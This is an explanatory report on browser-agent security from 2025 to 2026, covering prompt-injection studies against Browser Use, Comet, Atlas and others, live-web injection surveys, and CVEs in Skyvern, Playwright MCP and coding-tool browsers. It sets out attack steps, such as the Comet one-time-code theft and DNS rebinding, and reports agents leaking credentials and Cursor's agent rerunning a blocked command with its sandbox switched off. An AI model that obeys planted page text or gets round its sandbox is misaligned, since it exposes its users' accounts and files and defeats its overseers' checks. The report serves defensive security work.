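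The article also opens with a story that is not in the paper, in which hidden text in an internal GitHub issue caused a customer's agent to leak the chief technology officer's credentials during a 3 a.m. security exercise. It then describes an agent that emailed its stored session data to an attacker. Either incident may have happened, but the article gives no date, log or other detail that a reader could check, so the case with dummy passwords remains the only documented one.

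### What Browser Use changed

The maintainers' public response in May 2025 was brief. The release notes for version 0.1.45, reproduced in Safety's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), cover the security fix in one line, below a new command-line interface and a change to the window settings. They list no change to the prompt or the placeholders. The auditors accepted the fix as complete, and according to TechRadar's article, the fix came within days of their report.

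Browser Use's *Sensitive Data* documentation shows how developers using later versions can tie each secret to a site, so that the framework inserts a Google password only on Google's pages. The framework assumes encrypted `https` addresses unless the developer specifies otherwise, and rejects overly broad patterns such as `example.*`. The documentation also recommends an allowlist to guard against prompt injection. If the secret had been tied to GitHub, the ARIMLABS demonstration would have failed at the last step, because the framework would not have inserted the value on the demonstration server.

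But restricting a secret to a specific site remained optional. In July 2026, the first option shown in Browser Use's *Sensitive Data* still made secrets available on all websites.

According to Aikido (2025), a company that tracks software flaws, the placeholder scheme also failed in versions 0.7.8 to 0.11.0, which did not filter the agent's history before sending it to the model. If the result of an action contained a password, the model could receive the real value. The first affected version came out on 17 September 2025, and the fix, 0.11.1, came out on 12 December. During those three months, tying a secret to a site would not have fully protected it, because a model that has the real password can write it anywhere without using the placeholder.

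In November 2026, version 1.0 replaced the placeholders with a function called `type_secret`. If the developer has tied a secret to a site, the function checks the address of the frame that will receive the typing, using the address reported by the browser rather than by the page's scripts. If it can't establish that address, it types nothing. The framework also removes secrets, including encoded and reversed versions, from the text output of the model's code.

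In one respect, the new version protects passwords less well than the 0.x versions did. Browser Use acknowledges that Python code written by the model can now read stored secrets directly, whereas before the model could refer to them only by placeholder. The documentation advises running untrusted tasks in a container or virtual machine, which protects the rest of the computer but not the secrets supplied to the agent.

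| Setting | May 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Optional; faulty check until 0.1.45 | Optional; version 1.0 also blocks redirects, link clicks and pop-ups in most modes |
| Browser's own security features | Off by default | On by default in the last 0.x versions |
| Sites where the framework types a secret | Any | Any, unless the developer ties the secret to a site |
| Model's access to the real value | None through text, by design; possible through screenshots | Possible through its own code and through screenshots |
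| Detection of prompt injection | None | After the run, a second request to the same model reports suspected cases |

Some of the newer settings have exceptions that are easy to overlook. The last 0.x versions also accepted a list of prohibited sites, but Browser Use notes that they disable pattern matching for lists of 100 or more entries. An entry meant to block every subdomain of a site could stop working at that length. In version 1.0, the browser-level block does not apply when the agent takes over the user's open Chrome, including its logins.

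The company's hosted service similarly has developers list the hostnames where the agent may type each secret. Browser Use states that this does not restrict which sites the agent can visit, and that the agent may still be able to see a secret after typing it. If a shop's page embeds another company's payment form, the developer must also list that company's hostname before the agent can type a secret into the form.

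These checks restrict which site or frame can receive a secret, but not which field. Even if a password is restricted to GitHub, a misled agent could still type it into a comment box there, where the attacker can read it. The later 0.x documentation advised against storing login passwords as secrets and recommended that users log in beforehand and give the agent the saved cookies. A misled agent can still act in the account, but it can't reveal the password because it doesn't have it.

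## June 2025 to mid-2026: web pages take over agents in frameworks and consumer browsers

The ARIMLABS demonstration involved one agent, one page and two dummy passwords. In June 2025, Shapira and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev tried similar attacks on four agents, with nine aims. They assumed an attacker who could only put content where the agent would read it, for instance by posting a comment, buying an advertisement or sharing a document. The attacker could not change the agent's code or the user's instructions, or observe the model's reasoning.

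The group built a travel site, City-Explorer, where visitors could log in and leave comments. They acted as the attacker by posting comments that contained instructions in text or images, then gave each agent an ordinary task such as summarising the page. Browser Use ran in a clean browser on the user's machine, while Do Browser was an extension in the user's own browser. OpenOperator, a template that Browserbase built on Stagehand, used a remote browser with no stored logins. OpenAI's Operator also used a remote browser but could keep logins between sessions.

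| Harm | What the attack needs | Agent in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on the camera or microphone | A browser in which the user has already allowed it | Do Browser |
| Reading private messages or financial records | A logged-in session | None |
| Stealing a password or resetting it | Passwords the browser fills in, or a session | Do Browser |
| Sending a local file to the attacker | Access to the computer's files | Browser Use |
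| Ending the task early | Nothing | None |
| Trapping the agent in a loop | Nothing | OpenOperator |
| Posting, buying or emailing as the user | A logged-in session | Do Browser, Operator |
| Redirecting the agent to another site | Nothing | Operator |
| Giving the user a false answer | Nothing | Operator |

Do Browser joined the attacker's Google Meet call with the camera and microphone on. Its displayed reason was that the call would help it "get a better summary". On a Facebook login page, it made the hidden password readable and sent it to the attacker's server. Browser Use opened the computer's hosts file, which matches host names to network addresses, and submitted the contents to the attacker. That file rarely holds secrets, but the same steps would work on any file the agent's program has permission to read.

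Operator was harder to misuse because it usually asked before submitting anything. It posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name when the user had asked it to handle the summary "end-to-end" while they went for coffee, but the researchers found it much harder to get a comment posted without such wording.

The paper's headline success rate of 80% to 100% comes from further tests on Browser Use with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The group ran each attack 20 times per model. Redirection and denial of service succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs, and stealing files or posting on social media in 80% to 100%. With only 20 runs, a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The group also reworded some of the harder attacks until they worked, so the figures apply to an attacker who has tested and refined the attacks beforehand. This is easy to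 do against an open-source framework, since the attacker can install the same software.

Shapira and colleagues reported the attacks to all four makers. Browser Use replied that protection has to come from several layers, such as lists of permitted domains and accounts with limited privileges. The researchers mention no reply from the other three and no fix.

### Why a helpful note works better than a command

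When a user asks for a summary of a page, the model chooses the steps. If a comment claims that the page is out of date and links to a newer version, following the link seems sensible. The model doesn't have to abandon the user's goal, as it would if the comment openly told it to do something else. The models in the tests correctly described City-Explorer as a travel site, yet treated visiting BBC News or Twitter as a way to get more information.

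Operator was also less likely to warn of a possible injection, or to ask for approval, when the planted text was phrased as a recommendation rather than an order. An agent that asks before turning on a camera may not ask before opening a link, because opening links is most of what it does.

This advantage is plausible but unmeasured, because Shapira and colleagues report no test comparing the same attack worded as a suggestion and as a blunt command. The most effective wording also varied by model, and text made to look like a system message worked particularly well on GPT-4o.

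### Why the browser's own rules do not help

Websites can send a content security policy with each page to tell the browser where scripts, images and other resources may come from. If an attacker puts a script in a comment, the browser blocks it. The comments on City-Explorer contained only text or images of text, so the browser had nothing to block. The agent, which the user had chosen to run, acted on the comments using its own code. When it later filled in a form on the attacker's server, the attacker controlled the policy for that page.

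The same-origin policy restricts scripts, so it doesn't help either when the agent itself carries text from the user's email to the attacker's site.

Camera and file permissions have the same gap. Do Browser could turn on the camera because the user had once allowed Google Meet to use it, and the browser could not check who had arranged the call. A web page can normally access a local file only if the user picks it in a dialog, but Browser Use could open the file by its address, as a local program can.

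### Brave's attack on Perplexity Comet

Agentic browsers are consumer browsers with an agent built in or added as an extension. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described an attack on one of them, Perplexity's Comet, in *Agentic Browser Security*. Both work for Brave, which was developing a competing agent. They put instructions for the agent in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag that hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the post and pressed Comet's button for summarising a page.

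1. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
2. It went to Perplexity's login page at an address with an extra dot after the domain name. The browser treats this as a different domain, so the existing login did not apply, and the agent could request a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

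With these two pieces of information, the attacker could take over the Perplexity account. The user did nothing after pressing the button. None of the three sites used in the attack needed to have a security flaw of its own.

Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix on 27 July, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Chaikin and Sahib reported the problem again. They don't say how many times they tried the attack, so their demonstration shows that it could work but not how often.

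Brave later reported similar problems in other browsers. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's own site, OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its ChatGPT Atlas browser.

### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

Brave's attack depended on how one product handled one comment. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared what seven agentic browsers let their agents access. In late January and early February 2026, they tested the browsers on pages they had written about a person named Alice. The outer page stated that Alice liked cats, and a frame inside it, loaded from a different site, stated that she liked horses. An agent that answered "horses" when asked about Alice's favourite animals had received text from the other site.

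| Agent | Reads a frame from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads a password shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Only after permission to switch mode | No |
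| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An agent that can read another site's frame and type into the page can leak data. In the attack on Atlas in Agent Mode, instructions on a page told the agent to include the frame in its summary and enter the summary in a text box. The form then automatically submitted the text to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in the other direction, with the frame stealing text from the page around it. This version is more worrying because many sensitive sites block other sites from embedding them in a frame, while advertisements in frames are very common.

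Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft of another site's data only on Atlas, although some accounts of the study suggest that four browsers gave up such data to an attacker. Gemini, Claude and Comet met the technical conditions for the attack, but their models refused the simple instructions on the test page, and the researchers did not try to write better ones. The separation between sites in these three browsers therefore depended on the model continuing to refuse.

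Two other findings did not depend on frames. Claude for Chrome could run its own JavaScript in any page. In one test, instructions in an embedded frame led it to change the text of the surrounding page, though only after the user confirmed. When asked late in the experiments which animals Alice liked, Comet combined facts from pages it had visited earlier on different sites. It could likewise repeat a false bank phone number from a phishing page, even if the page contained no planted instructions.

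Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That objection has some basis, since the paper describes the injection used on Atlas as simplified, but it does not address the agent's access to other sites' frames. By the time of the University of Washington's news release, Perplexity had also declined the report, and Anthropic and Mozilla had not answered. None of the seven companies had announced a fix, and the release described no clear way to solve the problem without removing features. Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among the more restricted, had partly funded the work.

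Other researchers found the same lack of separation. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft on products it did not name because their makers had declined to coordinate on disclosure. Wang and colleagues used their benchmark, SOPBench, to show that agentic browsers often violate the same-origin policy even without an attack.

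### A game with the wrong answers

The model's refusal was the last barrier in three of the Washington tests. In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX published a way around such refusals that worked on six products: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on the attacker's page. The puzzle accepts only wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learns to give them. The last step is to copy text from the address "/code", which redirects to the user's work repository on GitHub. The agent copies login details from the repository and sends them to the attacker's page.

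All six agents completed the theft, and none flagged it as a breach of its rules. LayerX attributes this to the agents no longer treating their actions as having real consequences. The simpler explanation that copying the text was a step in the assigned task may be enough, since the user had asked the agent to win and the page set the rules. This extends the approach of *Mind the Web*, because the attacker no longer has to fit the instructions to a task the user chose for other reasons.

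The test used a plain text file rather than a real company's keys, and LayerX doesn't report how many attempts each product needed. The attack also works only if the user asks the agent to play a game on an unfamiliar site, which is less common than asking for a summary.

LayerX sent its reports between October 2025 and January 2026. According to its list, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. Anthropic tried to fix it, but the patch failed. Mascellino (2026) repeated these outcomes on 24 June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, after asking the companies for comment.

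The fix in Atlas covered one attack, and on 5 August 2026 Zenity Labs showed another at the Black Hat security conference. Callahan reports that it took over Atlas, Comet, Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Copilot in Edge when the user merely visited a compromised page. Some of the makers declined to patch it. Copilot had been unable to type into pages in the Washington tests six months earlier, so comparisons like these can go out of date quickly.

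### What carries over to open-source frameworks

Frameworks share the basic weakness, since Browser Use was one of the agents in *Mind the Web*. Four of the nine harms in that study need no login: ending the task, looping, redirection and false answers. A company that uses an agent to compare suppliers' prices could get a false price as easily from a browser with no logins as from a personal one. Stealing local files doesn't need a login either, and a framework on a developer's laptop is more exposed to that than an agent in a remote browser.

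The most alarming consumer demonstrations depend on the logins and permissions in the user's own browser. In a fresh profile, the Comet attack would have stopped at the first step because there would have been no Perplexity account to open. LayerX's redirect would have led to a GitHub page without access to the private repository, and the Google Meet attack would have lacked the camera permission it needed.

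This protection lasts only while the browser profile stays clean. Browser Use can take over the user's open Chrome browser, and Playwright MCP keeps logins between sessions by default. Even a framework that starts clean becomes exposed once it logs in to do a task, and Shapira and colleagues note that such an agent can leak whatever is in the accounts it opens. If the framework's capture includes frames, one login is enough for the frame attack from the Washington study, in which an advertisement steals text from the surrounding page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner excluded agents meant purely for automation, but expected them to share many of the weaknesses because they too act with the user's authority.

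A framework gives a company more control over how many accounts an agent can reach. The agent in Comet could use every site where the user had logged in, whereas a company can give an invoice agent one account that can only download invoices. A working allowlist would also have stopped several of the attacks. An agent limited to Reddit could not have fetched the code from Gmail. One limited to City-Explorer could not have sent a file to the attacker's server, though it could still have posted a comment there or returned a false summary.

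Frameworks are at a disadvantage in supervision. Operator's approval requests stopped many attempts, and the researchers got past them by having the user hand over the whole task and leave. An unattended agent in production always works under those conditions.

### Attacks found on live websites

All the attacks described so far were demonstrations on researchers' own pages or with test accounts. The evidence from the open web consists mostly of instructions found on pages, with little information about whether any agent followed them.

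Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web crawl, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and checked the matches by hand or in groups. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. Most were meant to make AI systems produce nonsense, keep them from reusing content, or expose them as bots. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the AI system's own instructions. Site owners had written most of the text. Comments and other visitor contributions, the route used against Comet, accounted for 1.4%.

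Almost all of these instructions (99%) were explicit commands to abandon the current task. The figure is this high partly because the search looked for 3,963 known phrases of roughly that kind. It would have missed a polite note recommending a newer version of the page. The crawl also missed most pages behind a login and any page that shows its instructions only to AI agents.

The team tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page. The models followed the page's instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received a Playwright snapshot. Small models given plain text complied most often, at 8%. Khodayari and colleagues think the snapshot helps because it preserves the page's structure. Part of the difference may also come from hidden text that is left out of the snapshot. These rates are far below those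 in *Mind the Web*, but the two can't be compared directly because the models here could only write a summary, and most of the instructions were crude and not adapted to the task.

Google searched the same public archive and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It found pranks, search-ranking tricks and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with a small number of attempts at theft or destruction that looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the growth may have started from very few cases. The archive did not include most social media.

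Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made a stronger claim in March 2026, writing that attackers were "actively" using such text as a weapon. Its twelve examples include pages that tell an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, make a donation or buy running shoes. Others are closer to jokes, such as an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The most elaborate is an advertisement for military-style glasses with 24 hidden attempts to get an automated reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system.

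The clearest sign of organised fraud comes from two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that one posed as software documentation to run a payment scam and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their sites in search results so that agents would be more likely to find them, then hid instructions in parts of the page that people do not see. Forcepoint, another security company, found ten more sets of instructions aimed at fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

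Neither the two web-wide searches nor Unit 42's report documents a user losing money or a password because one of these pages misled their browser agent. Scans of web pages were unlikely to find such a case, because a payment made by a misled agent appears in the victim's account, not on the page.

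## June 2025 to November 2026: ordinary software flaws around the agent

The attacks on Comet, Operator and Browser Use required a web page to mislead the model. But most of a browser agent is conventional software: a server that stores workflows, a port that accepts commands, a settings file containing keys, and sometimes a browser extension. A flaw in one of these parts can let an attacker bypass the model, however well the model resists planted instructions. The faulty allowlist check in Browser Use (CVE-2025-47241) was a milder case, because the agent still had to open the attacker's address.

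Since June 2025, public databases have listed at least six more flaws in open-source agent software.

| CVE | Software and affected versions | Score | What the attacker needs | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49619 | Skyvern up to 0.2.0 | 8.5 | An account on the Skyvern server | 0.2.1 |
| CVE-2026-82447 | Skyvern 0.2.1 to 1.0.44 | 8.7 | A low-privilege account, according to the CVE record | 1.0.45 |
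| CVE-2025-9611 | Playwright MCP before 0.0.40 | 7.2 | A user who visits the attacker's page while the server is running | 0.0.40 |
| CVE-2026-82637 | browser-use web-ui 2.0.0 to 3.0.0 | 6.9 | Network access to the interface | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-82640 | browser-use web-ui 2.0.0 to 3.0.0 | 6.8 | Read access to a folder on the machine | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-40289 | PraisonAI before 4.5.139, praisonaiagents before 1.5.140 | – | Network access to the browser bridge | 4.5.139 and 1.5.140 |

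The first score uses version 3.1 of CVSS and the others version 4.0, so a difference of a few tenths means little.

### A prompt field that ran code

A Skyvern workflow is a chain of blocks, each with its own task, such as navigating a site or asking a model a question. A block's prompt can contain placeholders, which Skyvern fills in using Jinja, a common Python template engine. If the prompt is `Find the invoices for {{ customer }}`, Jinja replaces `{{ customer }}` with the customer's name.

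Jinja evaluates whatever is between double braces as an expression, so `{{ 3 + 4 }}` becomes 7. A longer expression can move from one Python object to another until it reaches a function that runs operating system commands. Template injection is a flaw that lets an attacker get such an expression evaluated.

Skyvern treated the text in its prompt field as a template. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-49619 Detail* (2025), a logged-in user could type an expression into the prompt of a block such as Navigation v2, and the server would run it. NVD calls the code execution "blind", meaning the attacker doesn't get the command's output back directly and would have to make the command send it somewhere.

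This matters little on a developer's own laptop, since the person who edits the workflow usually controls the computer anyway, but it matters more on a shared server. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49619*, the flaw also affected Skyvern's cloud version, and one customer of a shared installation could have used it to take over the server and move on to other systems.

Skyvern's maintainers fixed the flaw on 3 June 2025, a day after its discovery. The security company Miggo examined the change and found that they had replaced Jinja's ordinary template class with its `SandboxedEnvironment`. The sandbox blocks expressions that use the special attributes an attacker would use to reach dangerous functions.

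Developers sometimes overestimate this sandbox. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, had a code comment stating that the sandbox blocks all access to attributes and methods. A later change, *fix(core): correct misleading jinja2 sandboxing comment*, explains that it blocks only special ones such as `__globals__`, while ordinary attributes and methods still work. What a template can do inside the sandbox therefore depends on which objects the framework passes to it.

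The databases differ on which versions of Skyvern were vulnerable. NVD lists 0.1.85 as the last vulnerable version, and Wiz accordingly recommends any later one. But OSV's *Skyvern has a Jinja runtime leak* (2025) also lists 0.2.0 as vulnerable, and Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements Used in a Template Engine* (2025) recommends 0.2.1 or higher. A company that followed Wiz's advice could have upgraded to 0.2.0 and still been vulnerable.

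The score of 8.5 also looks low. It is based on a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and none on availability, although someone who can run commands on a server can usually change files and stop the service too. Rating all three impacts as high would give 9.9.

### The "exploited" label

Exploit Intel's *Skyvern SSTI Remote Code Execution* (2025) marks this flaw as "exploited". It names no attacker, victim or incident, and its only stated basis is that the security company VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 27 December 2025.

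The page does link to three working exploits, including a module for Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks. Two of them credit the researcher Cristian Branet, so they come from security research and don't show that criminals used the flaw. The page also gives an EPSS estimate of about 74%, against 0.2% for the Browser Use allowlist flaw. But EPSS only forecasts exploitation, and public exploit code tends to raise the estimate.

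The label is therefore unconfirmed. VulnCheck may have based its listing on a real break-in, or on automated scans that tried the public exploit against any server they found. Either would be a good reason to update quickly, but neither the label nor the forecast shows that anyone has taken over a company's Skyvern server.

### The second rendering

The sandbox did not cover every place where Skyvern filled in a template. On 29 August 2026, VulnCheck published a second flaw, crediting the researcher hayato1121. VulnCheck's *Skyvern before 1.0.45 Sandbox Escape via TextPromptBlock* explains that one type of block, which sends a text prompt to a model, rendered the prompt twice, first inside the sandbox and then outside it. Attackers could supply a template expression through "workflow parameters or upstream block output".

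Upstream block output is the result of an earlier block in the same workflow. For example, the first block might extract a supplier's name from a website, and the second might insert it into the prompt `Write a short note about {{ supplier }}`.

1. The sandboxed pass replaces the placeholder with the extracted name. Jinja inserts the name as plain text and does not evaluate it, even if it contains double braces.
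2. The second pass takes the finished prompt as a new template. Any double braces in the supplier's name now count as template code, and Jinja evaluates them without a sandbox.

The sandbox works correctly in the first pass, but the dangerous text is still only data then, so there is nothing to block. Workflow parameters carry the same risk. A company might fill them from a web form or a spreadsheet of customer names, so the person who supplies the text may not be the person who runs the workflow.

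VulnCheck doesn't address whether the text could come from a web page, and its score assumes an attacker with a low-privilege account. But extracting text from pages is one of Skyvern's main uses, and Skyvern's changelog for June 2026 mentions the extraction output of its code blocks. If a workflow passes such output to a text prompt block, whoever wrote the page can probably supply the expression. The model would have to copy the expression exactly, since summarizing it or tidying it up would break it.

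A model that copies the text exactly may be doing what the user asked. If the user asks for a product code and the code on the page contains an expression, there is no injected instruction for the model to refuse. Even a model trained to resist prompt injection could therefore pass the expression on without any sign of trouble.

This route is an inference from how the flaw works, and neither VulnCheck nor OSV's *CVE-2026-82447* (2026) reports a test of it. If it works, an attacker needs no account. Rating the flaw as requiring a suitable workflow but no account would raise its score from 8.7 to 9.2, which is critical. CraftedSignal's *Skyvern TextPromptBlock Sandbox Escape* (2026) describes the attackers as unauthenticated but gives no reason for departing from the CVE record. It also reports that the flaw is not on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

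OSV lists 68 affected releases, beginning with 0.2.1, the release that fixed the first flaw. The second rendering may predate 0.2.1, but the record could start there because a "sandbox escape" requires a sandbox.

Both flaws let an attacker run code with the privileges of the Skyvern server, which may hold the logins for every site its agents use. In June 2026, Skyvern added a feature that lets agents fetch one-time passwords from a user's Gmail account. An intruder on a server using that feature might obtain both an account's password and the second factor meant to protect the account if the password leaks.

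### How a web page reaches a server on the user's own machine

Playwright MCP can run as a server on a developer's computer, where it accepts browser commands over HTTP. It listens on localhost (127.0.0.1), which other machines can't connect to, so the developers of such servers often leave out a login.

DNS rebinding gets around this by using the victim's own browser to make the connection. NVD's *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026) records that versions before 0.0.40 were vulnerable to it. An attack on a server on port 8931 would go as follows.

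1. The user opens a page at `attacker.example:8931` in any browser. DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, returns the address of the attacker's server, and the page loads with a script.
2. The attacker controls the DNS record for that name and now changes it to 127.0.0.1. The first answer was valid for only a short time, so the browser soon looks the name up again.
3. The script sends a request to `attacker.example:8931`. The browser connects to port 8931 on the user's own machine, where Playwright MCP is listening.
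4. The protocol, host name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the server as part of the attacker's site. The same-origin policy lets the script send commands and read the replies.

The script can then open pages, take screenshots and run code in the agent's browser without involving a language model. VulnCheck scored the flaw at 7.2, rating the possible disruption as high but the exposure of data as low. That understates the risk for some users, because Playwright MCP keeps logins between sessions by default, so the script can open a logged-in user's webmail and capture private messages in a screenshot.

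The fix checks the request's Host header, which the attacker can't change. Browsers fill this header with the host name from the requested address, so after the rebinding it still contains `attacker.example`, even though the connection goes to 127.0.0.1. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-9611* reproduces the patch, which adds a setting called `allowedHosts`. By default, the server accepts only requests for the host it listens on, so it refuses one for `attacker.example`.

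NVD describes the flaw as a missing check on a different header, Origin, which names the site a request comes from. Checking Host is more reliable here because browsers may omit Origin from requests they consider to be within one site, and rebinding makes them see the attacker's requests that way.

### Control interfaces without a login

Web-ui, the graphical interface for Browser Use, had a web page that required no login, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82637* (2026). Anyone who could reach the page could set the folders for recordings and downloads to any path, and web-ui would create them. It ran in a container as root, the user with full privileges, so it could create the folders almost anywhere in the container.

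The flaw scores only 6.9 because creating stray folders does little damage in itself. The missing login is the larger concern. The faulty function, `run_agent_task`, starts the agent, so a stranger who can set its folders can presumably also give it a task.

A second entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-82640* (2026), reports that web-ui stored its API keys for model calls unencrypted, in files with predictable names in a temporary folder. An attacker must be able to read files on the machine, which limits the flaw's severity score to 6.8, but could use a stolen key to run up charges on the owner's account.

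It is unclear whether a fix exists for either flaw. Both entries, published on 30 August 2026, describe version 3.0.0 as affected, but their version data also list 3.0.0 as the fixed release. Until the maintainers resolve the contradiction, users can't rely on an upgrade. They can keep the interface off public networks, put it behind a login, and replace any keys that others may have been able to read.

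PraisonAI is a framework for teams of agents. Its command `praisonai browser start` starts a small server that passes commands to a browser extension. Vulners' *PraisonAI Browser Server allows unauthenticated WebSocket clients to hijack connected extension sessions* attributes CVE-2026-40289 to a missing login and an origin check that attackers could bypass. Anyone who connected to the server could take over a running browser session.

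An attacker doesn't need rebinding in such a case. The bridge uses WebSocket, a type of connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages. The same-origin policy does not stop a web page from opening a WebSocket connection to another site, so the server has to check the Origin header. Even a correct check works only against web pages, because a program outside the browser can put any value in the header. The bridge therefore needed a secret shared only with its own extension.

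### Extensions that give the agent orders

Consumer browsers have a similar control channel. In September 2026, Forever Security showed that one malicious extension could take over the assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude extension. Gal Weizman, a researcher at the company, called the attack BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each assistant has a part inside the browser that can click, take screenshots or open files, and that accepts commands from one web page belonging to its maker. For Comet, that page is on perplexity.ai.

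Extensions cannot normally command the browser, but they can change web pages. Weizman's extension used two common permissions, one to alter pages and one to alter network traffic, to put its own code into the maker's page. From there it could send commands that appeared to come from the maker.

The extension's access depended on what each assistant could do. In Chrome, it could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone. In Comet, it could read files and control the agent, while in the other three it could control the agent but not read files. CISA scored the Chrome flaw (CVE-2026-0628) at 8.8, and Google fixed it in version 143.0.7499.192 in January 2026. The Edge flaw (CVE-2026-55945) had a score of 4.2, and Microsoft fixed it in version 150.0.4078.48 in July. That score may be too low, because an agent that can act in the user's accounts can do harm without opening local files.

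The other three findings have no CVE and rest on Forever Security's account. All five require the victim to have installed the attacker's extension, and the company reported no real attacks. Still, months earlier, CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* had reported a similar problem that let any other extension hijack the Claude extension.

In November, Weizman extended the method from the browser to the operating system. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which runs commands on their computer. *ThisBash Escape* describes how an extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code, even on a different computer signed in to the same account, so an extension on an employee's home computer could reach a work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same design.

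### The browsers inside coding tools

Coding assistants now often include a browser so that the agent can preview the website it is building. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in five of them under the name EMBRACE. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) lists three rules that ordinary browsers enforce: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read other files, and only the browser writes the address bar. Each of the five tools broke one of these rules.

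| Tool | What a page or local file could do | Status at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command, after the user pressed Enter once | Fixed on 1 October, with no version number |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address to the user and the agent | Fixed in version 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| OpenAI Codex | Read any file and send it to a server | Not fixed; OpenAI was working on it |
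| VS Code | Read any file and send it to a server | Not fixed; Microsoft rejected the report |
| Claude Desktop | Read any file and send it to a server | Unclear; Anthropic accepted a matching report from another company |

The dates and vendors' responses come from *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen found no matching fix in the release notes for VS Code 1.144.0 or Codex 0.166.0. He notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising, but considers the technical details well documented.

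The file theft starts with a project that looks like a routine financial report. When the developer asks the assistant to set it up, the assistant offers a link to an HTML file in the project, and a single click on that link is enough for the theft to work. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted local pages to their project folder, but the restriction didn't cover web workers, which are scripts that a page starts in the background. Codex had no such restriction. In the test, the page collected SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and access tokens for npm, a service for sharing code.

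Microsoft rejected the report because VS Code already asks users whether they trust a project folder. That argument has some merit, because a trusted project can usually run build scripts that read the same files. But someone who opens a report in a browser doesn't expect to be running a program. Weizman told Zorz that nobody can use these tools without clicking "Trust", so in practice "that prompt provides zero protection to the user".

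In the test on Cursor, the sandbox at first blocked the attacker's command. The agent then ran the command again with the sandbox switched off, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Forever Security notes that the outcome depended on the model.

### Which standard practices would have caught them

Security databases had categories for these mistakes long before browser agents existed. They list both Skyvern flaws under CWE-1336, the entry for template injection in a public catalogue of programming errors, and web-ui's unencrypted keys under CWE-312. In most cases, a program accepted a command because it seemed to come from a trusted source, such as the user's own machine, the maker's web page or an earlier step in the same workflow.

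The usual defense against template injection is to insert outside text as data and never evaluate it. UiPath, which sells automation software, offers this as a setting for its own agent. According to UiPath's *ScreenPlay Variable Security*, variables then serve "for substitution only". Putting a harmless sum in double braces into every input and checking that it reached the model unchanged would probably have found both Skyvern flaws. After the first repair, searching the code for every other place that renders a template should have turned up the second flaw.

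A login would have protected web-ui and the PraisonAI bridge. For a server on localhost, the framework can generate a random token at each start and pass it only to the program that needs it. This would also have stopped DNS rebinding, even without the Host check, because the attacker's script would not have the token. Running web-ui's container under an ordinary account would have limited where it could create folders. A secret store would have kept web-ui's keys out of temporary files.

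Updating promptly protects a company against flaws that have been fixed in a newer release, if the company knows about them. Cursor published no advisory for its fix, and an automated scanner that relies on OSV's data could wrongly accept web-ui 3.0.0 as safe.

BragJack is harder to prevent with these measures. Reviewing an extension's permissions would not have been enough, since ad blockers also need permission to change pages. A company can instead allow only approved extensions, or give the agent a browser profile with none installed.

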